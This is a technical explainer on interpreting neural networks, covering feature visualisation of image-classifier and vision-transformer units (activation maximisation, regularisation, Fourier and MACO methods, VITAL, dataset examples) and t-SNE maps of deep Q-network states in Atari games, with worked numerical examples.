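# Feature visualisation of image-model units and t-SNE maps of reinforcement-learning states

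## What units, layers and agent states are

Feature visualisation and t-SNE mapping are methods for describing what a neural network has learned. Researchers apply both after training, when the network's parameters no longer change. Feature visualisation produces an image to which one element inside an image model responds strongly. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) takes many inputs, such as thousands of screens from a video game, and places them as points on a flat map so that inputs which cause similar activity inside the network lie close together. Researchers developed feature visualisation mainly on networks that recognise images. They have used t-SNE on many kinds of data, including the internal activity of agents that learn to play games by trial and error. Both methods describe the network as a whole and don't explain why it gave a particular output.

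### From pixels to activations

An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs a score for each class in a fixed list. Much of the work on feature visualisation uses GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which won the classification task of a 2014 contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet chooses among 1,000 classes, such as "streetcar" or "labrador retriever". Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, given as 150,528 numbers that record the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel.

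Most of the computation happens in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides every filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large total wherever the image is bright on the left and dark on the right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the output scores match the labels.

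The next layer does the same to the totals of the layer before. In symbols, the number that filter $z$ of layer $n$ produces at position $(x,y)$ is

$$h_n[x,y,z] = \max\Big(0,\; b_z + \sum_{i,j,c} w_z[i,j,c]\; h_{n-1}[x+i,\,y+j,\,c]\Big),$$

where $w_z$ holds the filter's weights, $b_z$ is its constant, and $c$ runs over the filters of the previous layer (or over the three colours, in the case of the first). Stacking layers lets simple detectors feed complicated ones. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short summary of the work on GoogLeNet, gives the order as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The last layer turns all this into the 1,000 class scores.

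The number $h_n[x,y,z]$ is an activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the activations of one layer as a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the filter. Each cell of the block is a neuron, and all the cells for one filter make up a channel. GoogLeNet's layer "mixed4c", about halfway through the network, has 512 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, or 100,352 neurons. The 196 neurons of a channel share their weights and differ only in which patch of the image they receive. A description of the channel therefore applies to nearly all of them, which is why researchers usually study channels. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts over 5,000 channels in the nine main layers of InceptionV1.

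"Unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel. The literature uses these words loosely. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and *Learned Features* extends "unit" to entire layers.

### A layer's output as a point

An input's representation at a layer is the list of activations that the layer produces for it. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. If a layer had only two units, and a photograph gave them activations of 3.0 and 0.5, we could plot the photograph on graph paper at (3.0, 0.5). A photograph with activations of 2.9 and 0.6 would be close to it, and one with activations of 0.1 and 4.0 would be far away. We can't draw the space for a layer with 512 units, but we calculate distances in it the same way.

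For a convolutional layer, the list can contain the whole block of activations or only the 512 channel activations at a single position. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses the second option, picking one random position in each of a million images. This gives a million points in a space of about 512 dimensions.

Each unit is one axis of the space. Any weighted combination of units defines a direction $v$, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far a representation $h$ extends along it. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combine a unit that responds to black-and-white images with one that responds to mosaics, and the image they synthesise for the sum is a black-and-white mosaic.

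Researchers have disagreed about whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in activation space. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single units interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable, but at a lower rate than single units. That is a decent reason to begin with units, but it doesn't guarantee that a given unit represents only one thing.

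### An agent that plays Breakout

A classifier learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns by acting in an environment, receiving a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward.

The Atari 2600 game Breakout can illustrate the terms of reinforcement learning. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. If the player misses the ball, the player loses a life.

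- The **state** is what the agent receives at one time step. For Breakout this is usually the last four game frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving.
- The **action** is one of four joystick inputs: left, right, fire (which launches the ball), or nothing.
- The **reward** is the change in score since the previous step.
- The **policy**, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions from states. It may name one action for each state or give each action a probability.

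A good policy must take into account more than the next reward, because the bounce off the paddle that leads to a broken brick comes well before the brick breaks. The agent therefore uses the return, the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$, a brick that breaks 100 steps later still counts for about 37 per cent of its points. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The agent does not know the true value, so in practice the term means the agent's estimate. The value is low when the ball is heading for an undefended corner, and high when the ball has slipped behind the wall and is bouncing among the top bricks.

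A close relative, the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Anyone who had the right $Q$ could read a policy straight off it by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value. Q-learning builds up such a function from experience. After each step, in which action $a$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm makes the correction

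$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

If the current estimate for "left" is 2.0, the move earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 2.5, then the target for "left" is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or 3.475. The estimate moves part of the way from 2.0 to this target, by a fraction set by the learning rate $\alpha$.

### The deep Q-network

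Breakout has far too many possible screens for a table of values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the table with a convolutional network, the deep Q-network or DQN. It takes in a state and puts out one estimated value for each action. Apart from that output, it has the same parts as a small image classifier:

| Stage | Operation | Output | Numbers |
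|---|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |
| First convolutional layer | 32 filters | 20 × 20 × 32 | 12,800 |
| Second convolutional layer | 64 filters | 9 × 9 × 64 | 5,184 |
| Third convolutional layer | 64 filters | 7 × 7 × 64 | 3,136 |
| Last hidden layer | every unit connects to all 3,136 inputs | 512 | 512 |
| Output | one value per action | 4 in Breakout | 4 |

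Training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides of the Q-learning correction, averaged over transitions that the agent has stored from its own play:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $\theta^-$ an older copy of them, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. No term in this formula represents a ball, a paddle or a brick. If the network develops a unit that tracks the ball, that is because tracking the ball helps to predict the score.

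The last hidden layer assigns 512 numbers to every state. (That GoogLeNet's mixed4c also has 512 channels is a coincidence.) These numbers matter because the output layer has nothing else to work with. Each action value is a weighted sum of them,

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a,$$

so each action corresponds to a direction $w_a$ in a 512-dimensional space. Two states at the same point of that space get identical action values, whatever their pixels look like. If the points are merely close, the values can differ by at most $\|w_a\|$ times the distance between them. The converse fails: two states may have equal action values and lie far apart, since four outputs cannot pin down 512 coordinates. The layer can therefore hold distinctions between situations that make no difference to the current choice of action.

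### Global and local analysis

GoogLeNet gives a high score to "labrador retriever" when it processes a photograph of a labrador. Finding which channels raised the score for this photograph is an example of local analysis, which explains one output for one input. Its main tool is attribution, which divides the output among the pixels or hidden units that contributed to it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calculates a unit's contribution to a score $y$ as its activation times the rate at which the score rises with that activation, $h_i \, \partial y / \partial h_i$. For example, if a channel for floppy ears has an activation of 4, and the labrador score rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of activation, the channel's contribution is 2. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues describe this as a linear approximation and doubt that any existing attribution method is quite right. Attribution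 to the pixels produces a heatmap over the image, called a saliency map.

Global analysis describes what a unit, a layer or a policy does over many inputs. The same article reports that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which appear to respond to ears of different droopiness and length, and to different surroundings. Establishing these differences requires more than one photograph.

The first of two ways to set up such an analysis is to fix a unit and look for the inputs that excite it. Neuroscientists have long done this with living cells. Nguyen and colleagues recount that in the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat different images, and found that edges at a particular angle made the cell fire. Feature visualisation does the same for artificial networks. It either selects real inputs that strongly activate the unit, known as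 dataset examples, or synthesises an image by adjusting pixels step by step to increase the activation. Used without qualification, "feature visualisation" means the synthetic kind.

One can also fix a layer and use t-SNE to see which inputs it places close together. For an agent, one records the layer's 512 numbers for each of many states, and t-SNE turns each list into a position on the page, keeping near neighbours near where possible. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point.

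Answering one question does not answer the other. A map may place two Breakout screens side by side without showing what the network's representations of them have in common. A picture of one unit shows a pattern, but the unit is one of thousands, and networks seldom use units in isolation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares units to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a learner of English much less than common words do.

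A map also depends on the inputs used to make it. The activation atlases show only activations that occur in the sampled ImageNet photographs. Maps of an agent's states are more limited, because the states usually come from the agent's own play and so exclude situations that its policy avoids. The limitation is greatest in games with procedural generation, which build each level at random from rules so that an agent cannot simply memorise them. Any sample from such a game covers only a small fraction of what the agent could meet.

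### Where the methods come from

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced synthesised inputs under the name "activation maximization", using small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE as a general tool for high-dimensional data. Mnih and colleagues (2015) applied it to agents, mapping the last hidden layer of a DQN that had played Space Invaders.

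Few have followed them. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and finds three about visualising an agent's latent space, meaning its internal representations. All three study DQNs on Atari games, and two are by the same three researchers, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor. The survey counts 32 papers on saliency maps, the local alternative.

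The count is somewhat low. Saulières found the papers through twelve earlier surveys, their citations and a search for keywords such as "explainable" and "interpretable", which can miss work described in other terms. The three papers do not include the Space Invaders map, and the survey lists a 2020 study by Hilton and colleagues, which applied feature visualisation to an agent in the game CoinRun, under saliency maps. Even with such cases added, claims about what agents represent internally rest on a handful of experiments, mostly on a few old video games.

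## Making an image that activates a unit

Activation maximisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the input image to make a unit activate more strongly. For each pixel, it calculates how much the unit's activation would rise if that pixel were slightly brighter, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats. After a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, an image that began as random noise activates the unit strongly. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and most feature visualisation still relies on it.

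Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph. Most of the research concerns $R$, or something that does the same job, because without it the result is usually unreadable.

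### The procedure step by step

One first chooses the number to maximise. *Feature Visualization* lists five options, given here in the notation of the previous section, with $s_k$ for the score of class $k$:

| Target | Number to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | $h_n[x,y,z]$ |
| A channel | $\sum_{x,y} h_n[x,y,z]$ |
| A whole layer | $\sum_{x,y,z} h_n[x,y,z]^2$ |
| A class, before softmax | $s_k$ |
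| A class, after softmax | $e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$ |

The neuron objective affects only the patch of the image that feeds into the neuron. The channel objective rewards the same pattern at every position, so it tends to fill the picture with copies. The layer objective, known as DeepDream, uses the squared activation $h^2$. Its derivative is $2h$, so an activation of 4 gets twice the push of an activation of 2, and the procedure exaggerates whatever the layer already detects.

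For a class, one can maximise either the raw score, or logit, or the probability that the softmax function computes from all the logits. The probability can rise without the class's own score rising. For example, if three classes each have a score of 2, each has a probability of 0.33. Lowering the other two scores to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.96 while its score stays at 2. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the logit for this reason. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better pictures from logits, though they mention that the reason may instead be that softmax makes the optimisation harder.

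The target can also be a direction in a layer's activation space or a learned feature. For a direction $v$, *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises $h(x)\cdot v / \|h(x)\|$, which grows as the layer's representation $h(x)$ of the image $x$ turns towards $v$. *SALVE* (2025) maximises features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions.

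Next comes a starting image, normally random noise. Different noise leads to somewhat different results. Then the program runs the image through the network, works backwards from the activation to the pixels, and obtains the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$, which holds one slope for every number in the image. Training uses the same calculation, but there it changes the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move:

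$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right).$$

If the activation rises by 0.3 for each unit of red at some pixel, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the step adds 0.03 to the pixel's red. The function $r$ then makes the image slightly more regular. Yosinski and colleagues use $r$ instead of the penalty $R$ because $r$ can be an operation that is not the gradient of any penalty. The simplest choice of $r$ is decay, $r(x) = (1-\theta)x$, which shrinks every value a little and keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. Their network receives each image with the average ImageNet image subtracted, so decay pulls the picture towards that average.

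Finally, researchers fix the number of steps in advance, because the activation usually doesn't reach a clear maximum at which to stop. The recipes below use between 256 and 2,560 steps.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

Without regularisation, the resulting image is a fine, meaningless texture that the network still responds to strongly. Yosinski and colleagues report that such images typically contain extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns (where brightness changes over one or two pixels), and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement.

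One reason is the number of pixels. Over small distances a network behaves almost like a linear function, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. GoogLeNet takes 150,528 input numbers. If the activation's slopes with respect to these numbers average 0.001 in size, shifting every number by 0.1 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 15 to it. Nothing in the calculation makes neighbouring pixels change together, so the combined change looks like noise. Adversarial examples work in the same way. Small changes to a photograph, often invisible to people, make a classifier give the wrong label.

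Another reason is the layers that shrink the image. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time. Along one row, a filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two positions of the filter, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 under one. If all the filter's weights are equal, the gradient along the row alternates 1, 2, 1, 2, and in two dimensions it forms a checkerboard, even though neither the input nor the filter contains that pattern. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block, has a similar effect because the gradient flows back only to that activation. *Feature Visualization* shows checkerboards appearing at each such layer, but Olah and his co-authors write that they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

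It is also unclear how much of the noise is an artefact. Zhu and Cangelosi cite research in which networks classify images correctly using fine detail that people can't recognise. If a network relies on such detail, a noisy picture partly shows what the network responds to. The noise is weaker in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which suggests that it depends on the trained weights as well as the layout of the layers. Any method of reducing the noise therefore risks removing real information along with the artefacts.

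### Penalising fine detail

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation, the usual penalty of this kind, adds up those differences over the whole image. *SALVE* still uses it, together with a penalty on large pixel values:

$$\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda_{L2}\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x).$$

Blurring the image between steps has much the same effect. Yosinski and colleagues save time by blurring only every few steps, which works because several narrow blurs are equivalent to one wide one.

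An example with four pixels shows what such a penalty does. The pixels form a ring, so each has two neighbours. A unit responds to them with the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, where

$$w = 1\cdot(1,1,-1,-1) + 1.5\cdot(1,-1,1,-1) = (2.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5,\,-2.5).$$

The first pattern is an edge, with two bright pixels next to two dark ones. The second alternates from pixel to pixel, which is the finest detail four pixels can hold. The task is to maximise

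$$w\cdot x - \tfrac12\Big(\|x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i (x_i - x_{i+1})^2\Big).$$

Write the image as $p$ times the edge plus $q$ times the alternating pattern. Then $\|x\|^2 = 4p^2 + 4q^2$. The squared neighbour differences add up to $8p^2 + 16q^2$, because the alternating pattern changes at every pixel and the edge at only two places. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad q = \frac{1.5}{1+4\lambda}.$$

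| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, $p$ | 1 | 0.33 |
| Alternating pattern, $q$ | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Ratio $p/q$ | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Image | (2.5, −0.5, 0.5, −2.5) | (0.63, 0.03, −0.03, −0.63) |

With the penalty, the picture looks like a soft edge. The unit's weight on the alternating pattern is still one and a half times its weight on the edge, but someone who saw only the second image would conclude that the edge has the larger weight. They couldn't detect the distortion from the activation either, because the second image produces 97 per cent of the activation of the first when both are scaled to the same overall contrast.

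The penalty cuts the alternating pattern to a fifth of its size, whether the pattern is an artefact of a strided layer or something the unit detects, such as finely woven cloth. It also weakens the edges found in real images, because they contain high frequencies too. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves sharp edges, reduces this damage somewhat.

### Shifting and rotating the image

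A second remedy is to shift or rotate the image slightly at random before each step, for instance by a few pixels or degrees. In effect, this maximises the average activation $\mathbb{E}_\tau[a(\tau(x))]$ over random transformations $\tau$, so it no longer favours patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position.

Suppose the image shown to the four-pixel unit stays in place half the time and moves one pixel round the ring the other half. The alternating pattern gives a response of 6 in place and −6 after the move, which averages to zero. The edge gives 4 and 0, which averages to 2. The random shift therefore eliminates the finest pattern without a penalty term in the formula. In a real network, shifts also change where each pixel falls on the grid of a strided layer, so a checkerboard that activates the unit strongly at one alignment fails to do so at the next.

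This remedy introduces its own bias. The picture must activate the unit at every tilt and size the researcher allows, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment comes out faint or missing. Researchers also choose the range of transformations by looking at the results. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and larger transformations.

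### Learned image priors

Penalties and random shifts encode crude assumptions about what photographs look like. A second network trained on real photographs can impose more detailed assumptions. A common version uses a generator $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $c$ into a realistic image. The procedure adjusts $c$, rather than the pixels, to maximise $a(G(c))$. Because every image comes from the generator, high-frequency noise is unlikely to appear. This prior is strong enough that even the softmax probability becomes a sensible target.

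Images made with a learned generator are the most photorealistic, but it's hard to tell which of their features come from the network being studied and which from the generator. If a unit responds only to dog fur, a generator trained on photographs of dogs may add eyes, ears and a lawn, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the unit detects whole dogs.

A generator may also be unable to draw what the unit responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests DEXTER, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate the target. On one sparse-autoencoder feature of the image model DINOv3, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. The prompt had to consist of words, and this feature probably has no good description in words. This is only one feature. The failure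 was visible because the activation was low, but when a generator adds a dog to a patch of fur, the activation stays high and doesn't reveal the addition.

### Optimising in a Fourier basis

The remedy that did most for the 2017 pictures changes the variables and leaves the objective alone. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The procedure adjusts the coefficients $c$ of the waves and computes the image as

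$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot c),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, and $w$ now holds one scale factor for each frequency, larger for broad waves than for fine ones. In photographs, broad waves carry far more energy. The factors allow for this, so that equal coefficients correspond to a natural mixture.

Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue channels of a photograph are strongly correlated. A bright pixel usually has high values in all three. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and uses a matrix factorisation, the Cholesky decomposition, to build three new colour axes that vary independently.

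Such a change of variables is called preconditioning in optimisation theory. It changes how fast the procedure moves in each direction, but not which images have the highest activation. In the four-pixel example with $\lambda = 0$, halving the scale of the alternating pattern makes a plain gradient step move that pattern a quarter as fast, because its slope is half as steep and each unit of the new variable changes the image by half as much. If we start from a blank image and choose the step size so that the edge covers a tenth of its remaining distance at each step, then after 10 steps the edge has reached 0.65 and the alternating pattern 0.34, a ratio of 1.94. After 200 steps the ratio of edge to alternating pattern is 0.67, the same as without preconditioning.

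The image depends on when the optimisation stops. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether their preconditioner only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to a different result. They found that ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it hadn't converged, and that preconditioning reduces high-frequency patterns even when every other regulariser is off. If no run ever converges, the distinction matters little in practice. Smooth shapes and natural colours appear early partly because the chosen variables favour them.

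### The 2017 recipe

The pictures in *Feature Visualization* combine the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis with random transformations. The program takes 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it does the following to the image before running it through the network:

1. pads it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges
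2. shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels
3. scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
4. rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels
6. crops the padding.

This method is still used. *Probing the Probes* applies it to directions that represent concepts such as "car" and "pool table", after finding that plain ascent still gave high-frequency artefacts. Zhu and Cangelosi use a Fourier basis with 1,000 steps for three convolutional networks and one transformer, and compare the results by eye. MobileNet, the smallest network, tends to produce many small ladybirds for the class "ladybug", and the transformer produces more diffuse pictures without clear boundaries.

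### Vision transformers

By the early 2020s, many of the best image models were vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels in the usual sense. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers (768 in the common model ViT-B/16). Attention layers let the patches exchange information, using three further lists for each patch, called its queries, keys and values. After each attention layer, a feed-forward layer expands each patch's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768.

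In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) asked which of these numbers make good targets. Their objective, the counterpart of the channel objective, sums one entry of the list over all patches. For the 3,072 entries inside the feed-forward layer, this produces readable pictures that progress from textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones, as in convolutional networks. For queries, keys and values, it produces mostly high-frequency patterns, especially in deep layers.

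Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network represents many more than 768 concepts with 768 numbers, so each number responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it. Another explanation may be that their regularisers suit one kind of layer better than another.

Their settings differ a good deal from those used in 2017. They change the pixels directly, taking 400 steps with Adam while the learning rate falls from 0.1 to zero. They shift the image by up to 32 pixels, change its colours at random, and add random noise that fades out over the run. They weight a total variation penalty at 0.00005. Each step averages over eight altered copies of the image.

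They applied the method to 38 models and judged the pictures mainly by eye, alongside real images. In one case the synthetic picture looked like gravel. The ImageNet photograph that activated the feature most strongly showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the feature was responding to the gravel, not the lizard. They also examined CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The synthetic picture for one of its features showed skulls and tombstones, and the feature also responded to photographs of bloody weapons and zombies.

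*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) adds a control by running the same procedure on an untrained transformer with random weights. Any pattern that appears in those pictures must come from the architecture or the regularisers. The pictures from trained models looked different, though the comparison was again made by eye.

### MACO: natural frequencies by constraint

Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 recipe fails on modern networks, no matter how many transformations are added. They used a vision transformer to produce 10 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and on average these had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs. Pictures from older networks such as VGG showed no such excess. They think the scale factors that favour low frequencies are too weak for very deep models, so high-frequency patterns eventually appear in the pictures.

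Their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, takes away the procedure's control over the strength of the waves. It sets every magnitude to the average for ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

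MACO's focus on phase is based on psychological experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. It needs only two transformations, which are adding random noise and taking a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. Each run takes 256 steps. MACO averages the pixel gradients over the run and makes areas transparent if they changed little.

Applied to the four-pixel ring, MACO would fix the ratio of edge to alternating pattern before optimisation begins. Optimisation could then change only where the edge falls and which pixels of the alternating pattern are bright. This prevents an excess of fine detail, but it also prevents a faithful picture of a unit that responds mostly to fine detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some features, including spurious ones.

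They compared MACO with the 2017 recipe and with optimisation in pixel space on three networks, using 500 class pictures. Three automatic scores measured different things:

- The plausibility score is the distance from a picture to real images of its class in the network's own layers. MACO reduced it on all three networks, for example from 1,817 to 1,097 on the transformer ViT.
- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of pictures with a set of real images. Here the gain was small, from 258 to 242 on ViT.
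- The transfer score is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. For pictures from ViT, six classifiers managed 48 to 84 per cent with MACO, against 25 to 62 per cent with the 2017 recipe.

In a test with 174 participants, MACO also helped people predict a network's response, while the 2017 pictures gave no significant benefit. All of these tests used class outputs, so they give no evidence about units in hidden layers, where researchers mostly want to use the method.

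Another experiment removed parts of MACO and tested it on a transformer called FlexiViT. Without the crop and the noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images were less natural on both realism measures. The 2017 recipe also had a higher class score without transformations, 12.4 compared with 3.2. Regularisation therefore greatly reduces activation, and the images researchers choose to show are not the ones that activate a unit most.

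Researchers have since used MACO as a standard tool. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to make an image for the summed activation of a group of neurons.

### VITAL: matching real activations

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image that produces the same distribution of activations in the network's layers as real images do, instead of one that maximises the activation. For a class, the real images are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches of training images that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

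The comparison works channel by channel and ignores position. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the current image gives activations of 4, 1, 3 and 0. The program sorts the activations of each real image and averages the sorted lists, which gives, say, 3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It then assigns these values by rank, so the largest activation gets the largest target, and the targets in the original order are 3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0. The loss is the average squared gap, here 1.97, and most of it comes from the position with activation 3 and target 0.5. Ordinary maximisation would increase that second strong response. VITAL reduces it because the real images contain only one object that strongly activates the channel, and this prevents the repeated motifs of earlier methods.

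A hidden unit that detects beaks will have many photographs of birds on grass among its top patches, so the matching would reproduce the grass too. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit, computed with an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Activations that don't contribute to the beak unit then drop out. VITAL still applies small penalties on total variation and pixel size. It takes about 40 seconds to make a class picture, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

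Görgün and colleagues tested whether classifiers recognise the pictures. In the table below, the first number is the percentage of pictures that the visualised network assigns to the right class, and the second is the percentage for CLIP, which was not used to make them. The last column gives CLIP's result on real photographs.

| Network | 2017 Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
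| ResNet50 | 21 / 7 | 29 / 13 | 100 / 67 | 69 |
| DenseNet121 | 16 / 5 | 9 / 9 | 100 / 59 | 71 |
| ConvNeXt | 60 / 3 | 66 / 7 | 100 / 64 | 66 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25 / 2 | 44 / 4 | 100 / 68 | 65 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17 / 10 | 25 / 18 | 90 / 56 | 66 |

MACO's low figures are surprising given its transfer scores in tests by Fel and colleagues, where other classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of the pictures it made from a ResNet-family network. The two teams used different versions of the network and different image sizes, and each team's own method won the comparison it ran, so neither set of results is enough to judge how good MACO is.

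Testing generated images on the network used to make them is also a weak test. Images from DeepInversion, an earlier method that optimises the class score directly while matching feature statistics, are classified with 100 per cent accuracy by ResNet50 but only 30 per cent by CLIP.

Görgün and colleagues tested 90 hidden units of ResNet50, comparing each unit's activation on synthetic pictures with its activation on the 50 real images that activate it most. The score is the probability that a synthetic picture activates the unit more than a real one. MACO scored 0.26 and the Fourier method 0.31, so their pictures, which were supposed to maximise activation, usually activated the units less than real photographs did. VITAL scored 0.56, which is clearly better, but a method that imitates the strongest real patches should score about 0.5 if it works at all. In a study with 58 participants, people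 also rated VITAL's pictures of hidden units higher than MACO's. In a separate test, 42 people predicted which of two images would activate a hidden unit more, and they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL's pictures and 89 per cent with MACO's.

Visualisation still fails for some classes. Images of complicated objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners are jumbled, a Persian cat loses its local structure, and the scorpion and water snake images from ViT-L-32 are unrecognisable.

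The larger worry is how much of the picture comes from the reference photographs. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures more often than real photographs, so they are more typical of the class than real examples are. Görgün and colleagues also contaminated the reference set for ResNet50 with images from outside the class. With 20 such images, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 67 to 47 per cent, although the network under study had not changed. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of the pictures to the intended class.

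## Finding the full range of what a unit responds to

An optimised image shows one input that produces an extreme activation in a unit. For a unit that responds to dog faces, whole dogs in profile and brown carpet, optimisation may produce only dog faces, because gradient ascent follows the pattern that raises the activation fastest from its starting point. To find the other inputs the unit responds to, researchers either look at its responses to real images or optimise several images together while making them differ from one another.

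### Dataset examples

Researchers collect dataset examples by running a large set of images through the network, preferably images from outside its training set, and sorting them by the unit's activation. A channel has an activation at each position, so they usually keep the largest for each image and crop the image to the patch that produced it.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that most explanation methods show only the images at the top of this list. That can mislead, because a unit may also respond more weakly to many other images. Suppose a unit's 20 strongest images all show dog faces, with activations around 9, and another 400 images show carpet, with activations around 4. The next layer multiplies both sets of activations by the same weight. Over the whole dataset, the activations total about 180 for dog faces and 1,600 for carpet, so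 most of the unit's total contribution to that layer comes from carpet images.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divides the range from zero to the unit's highest activation into ten equal intervals and picks images at random from each. Picking at random from the whole dataset would draw nearly every example from the bottom interval, because most positions in an image activate a given unit weakly or not at all. Equal intervals hide how common each level of activation is, so it is worth recording how many images fall into each.

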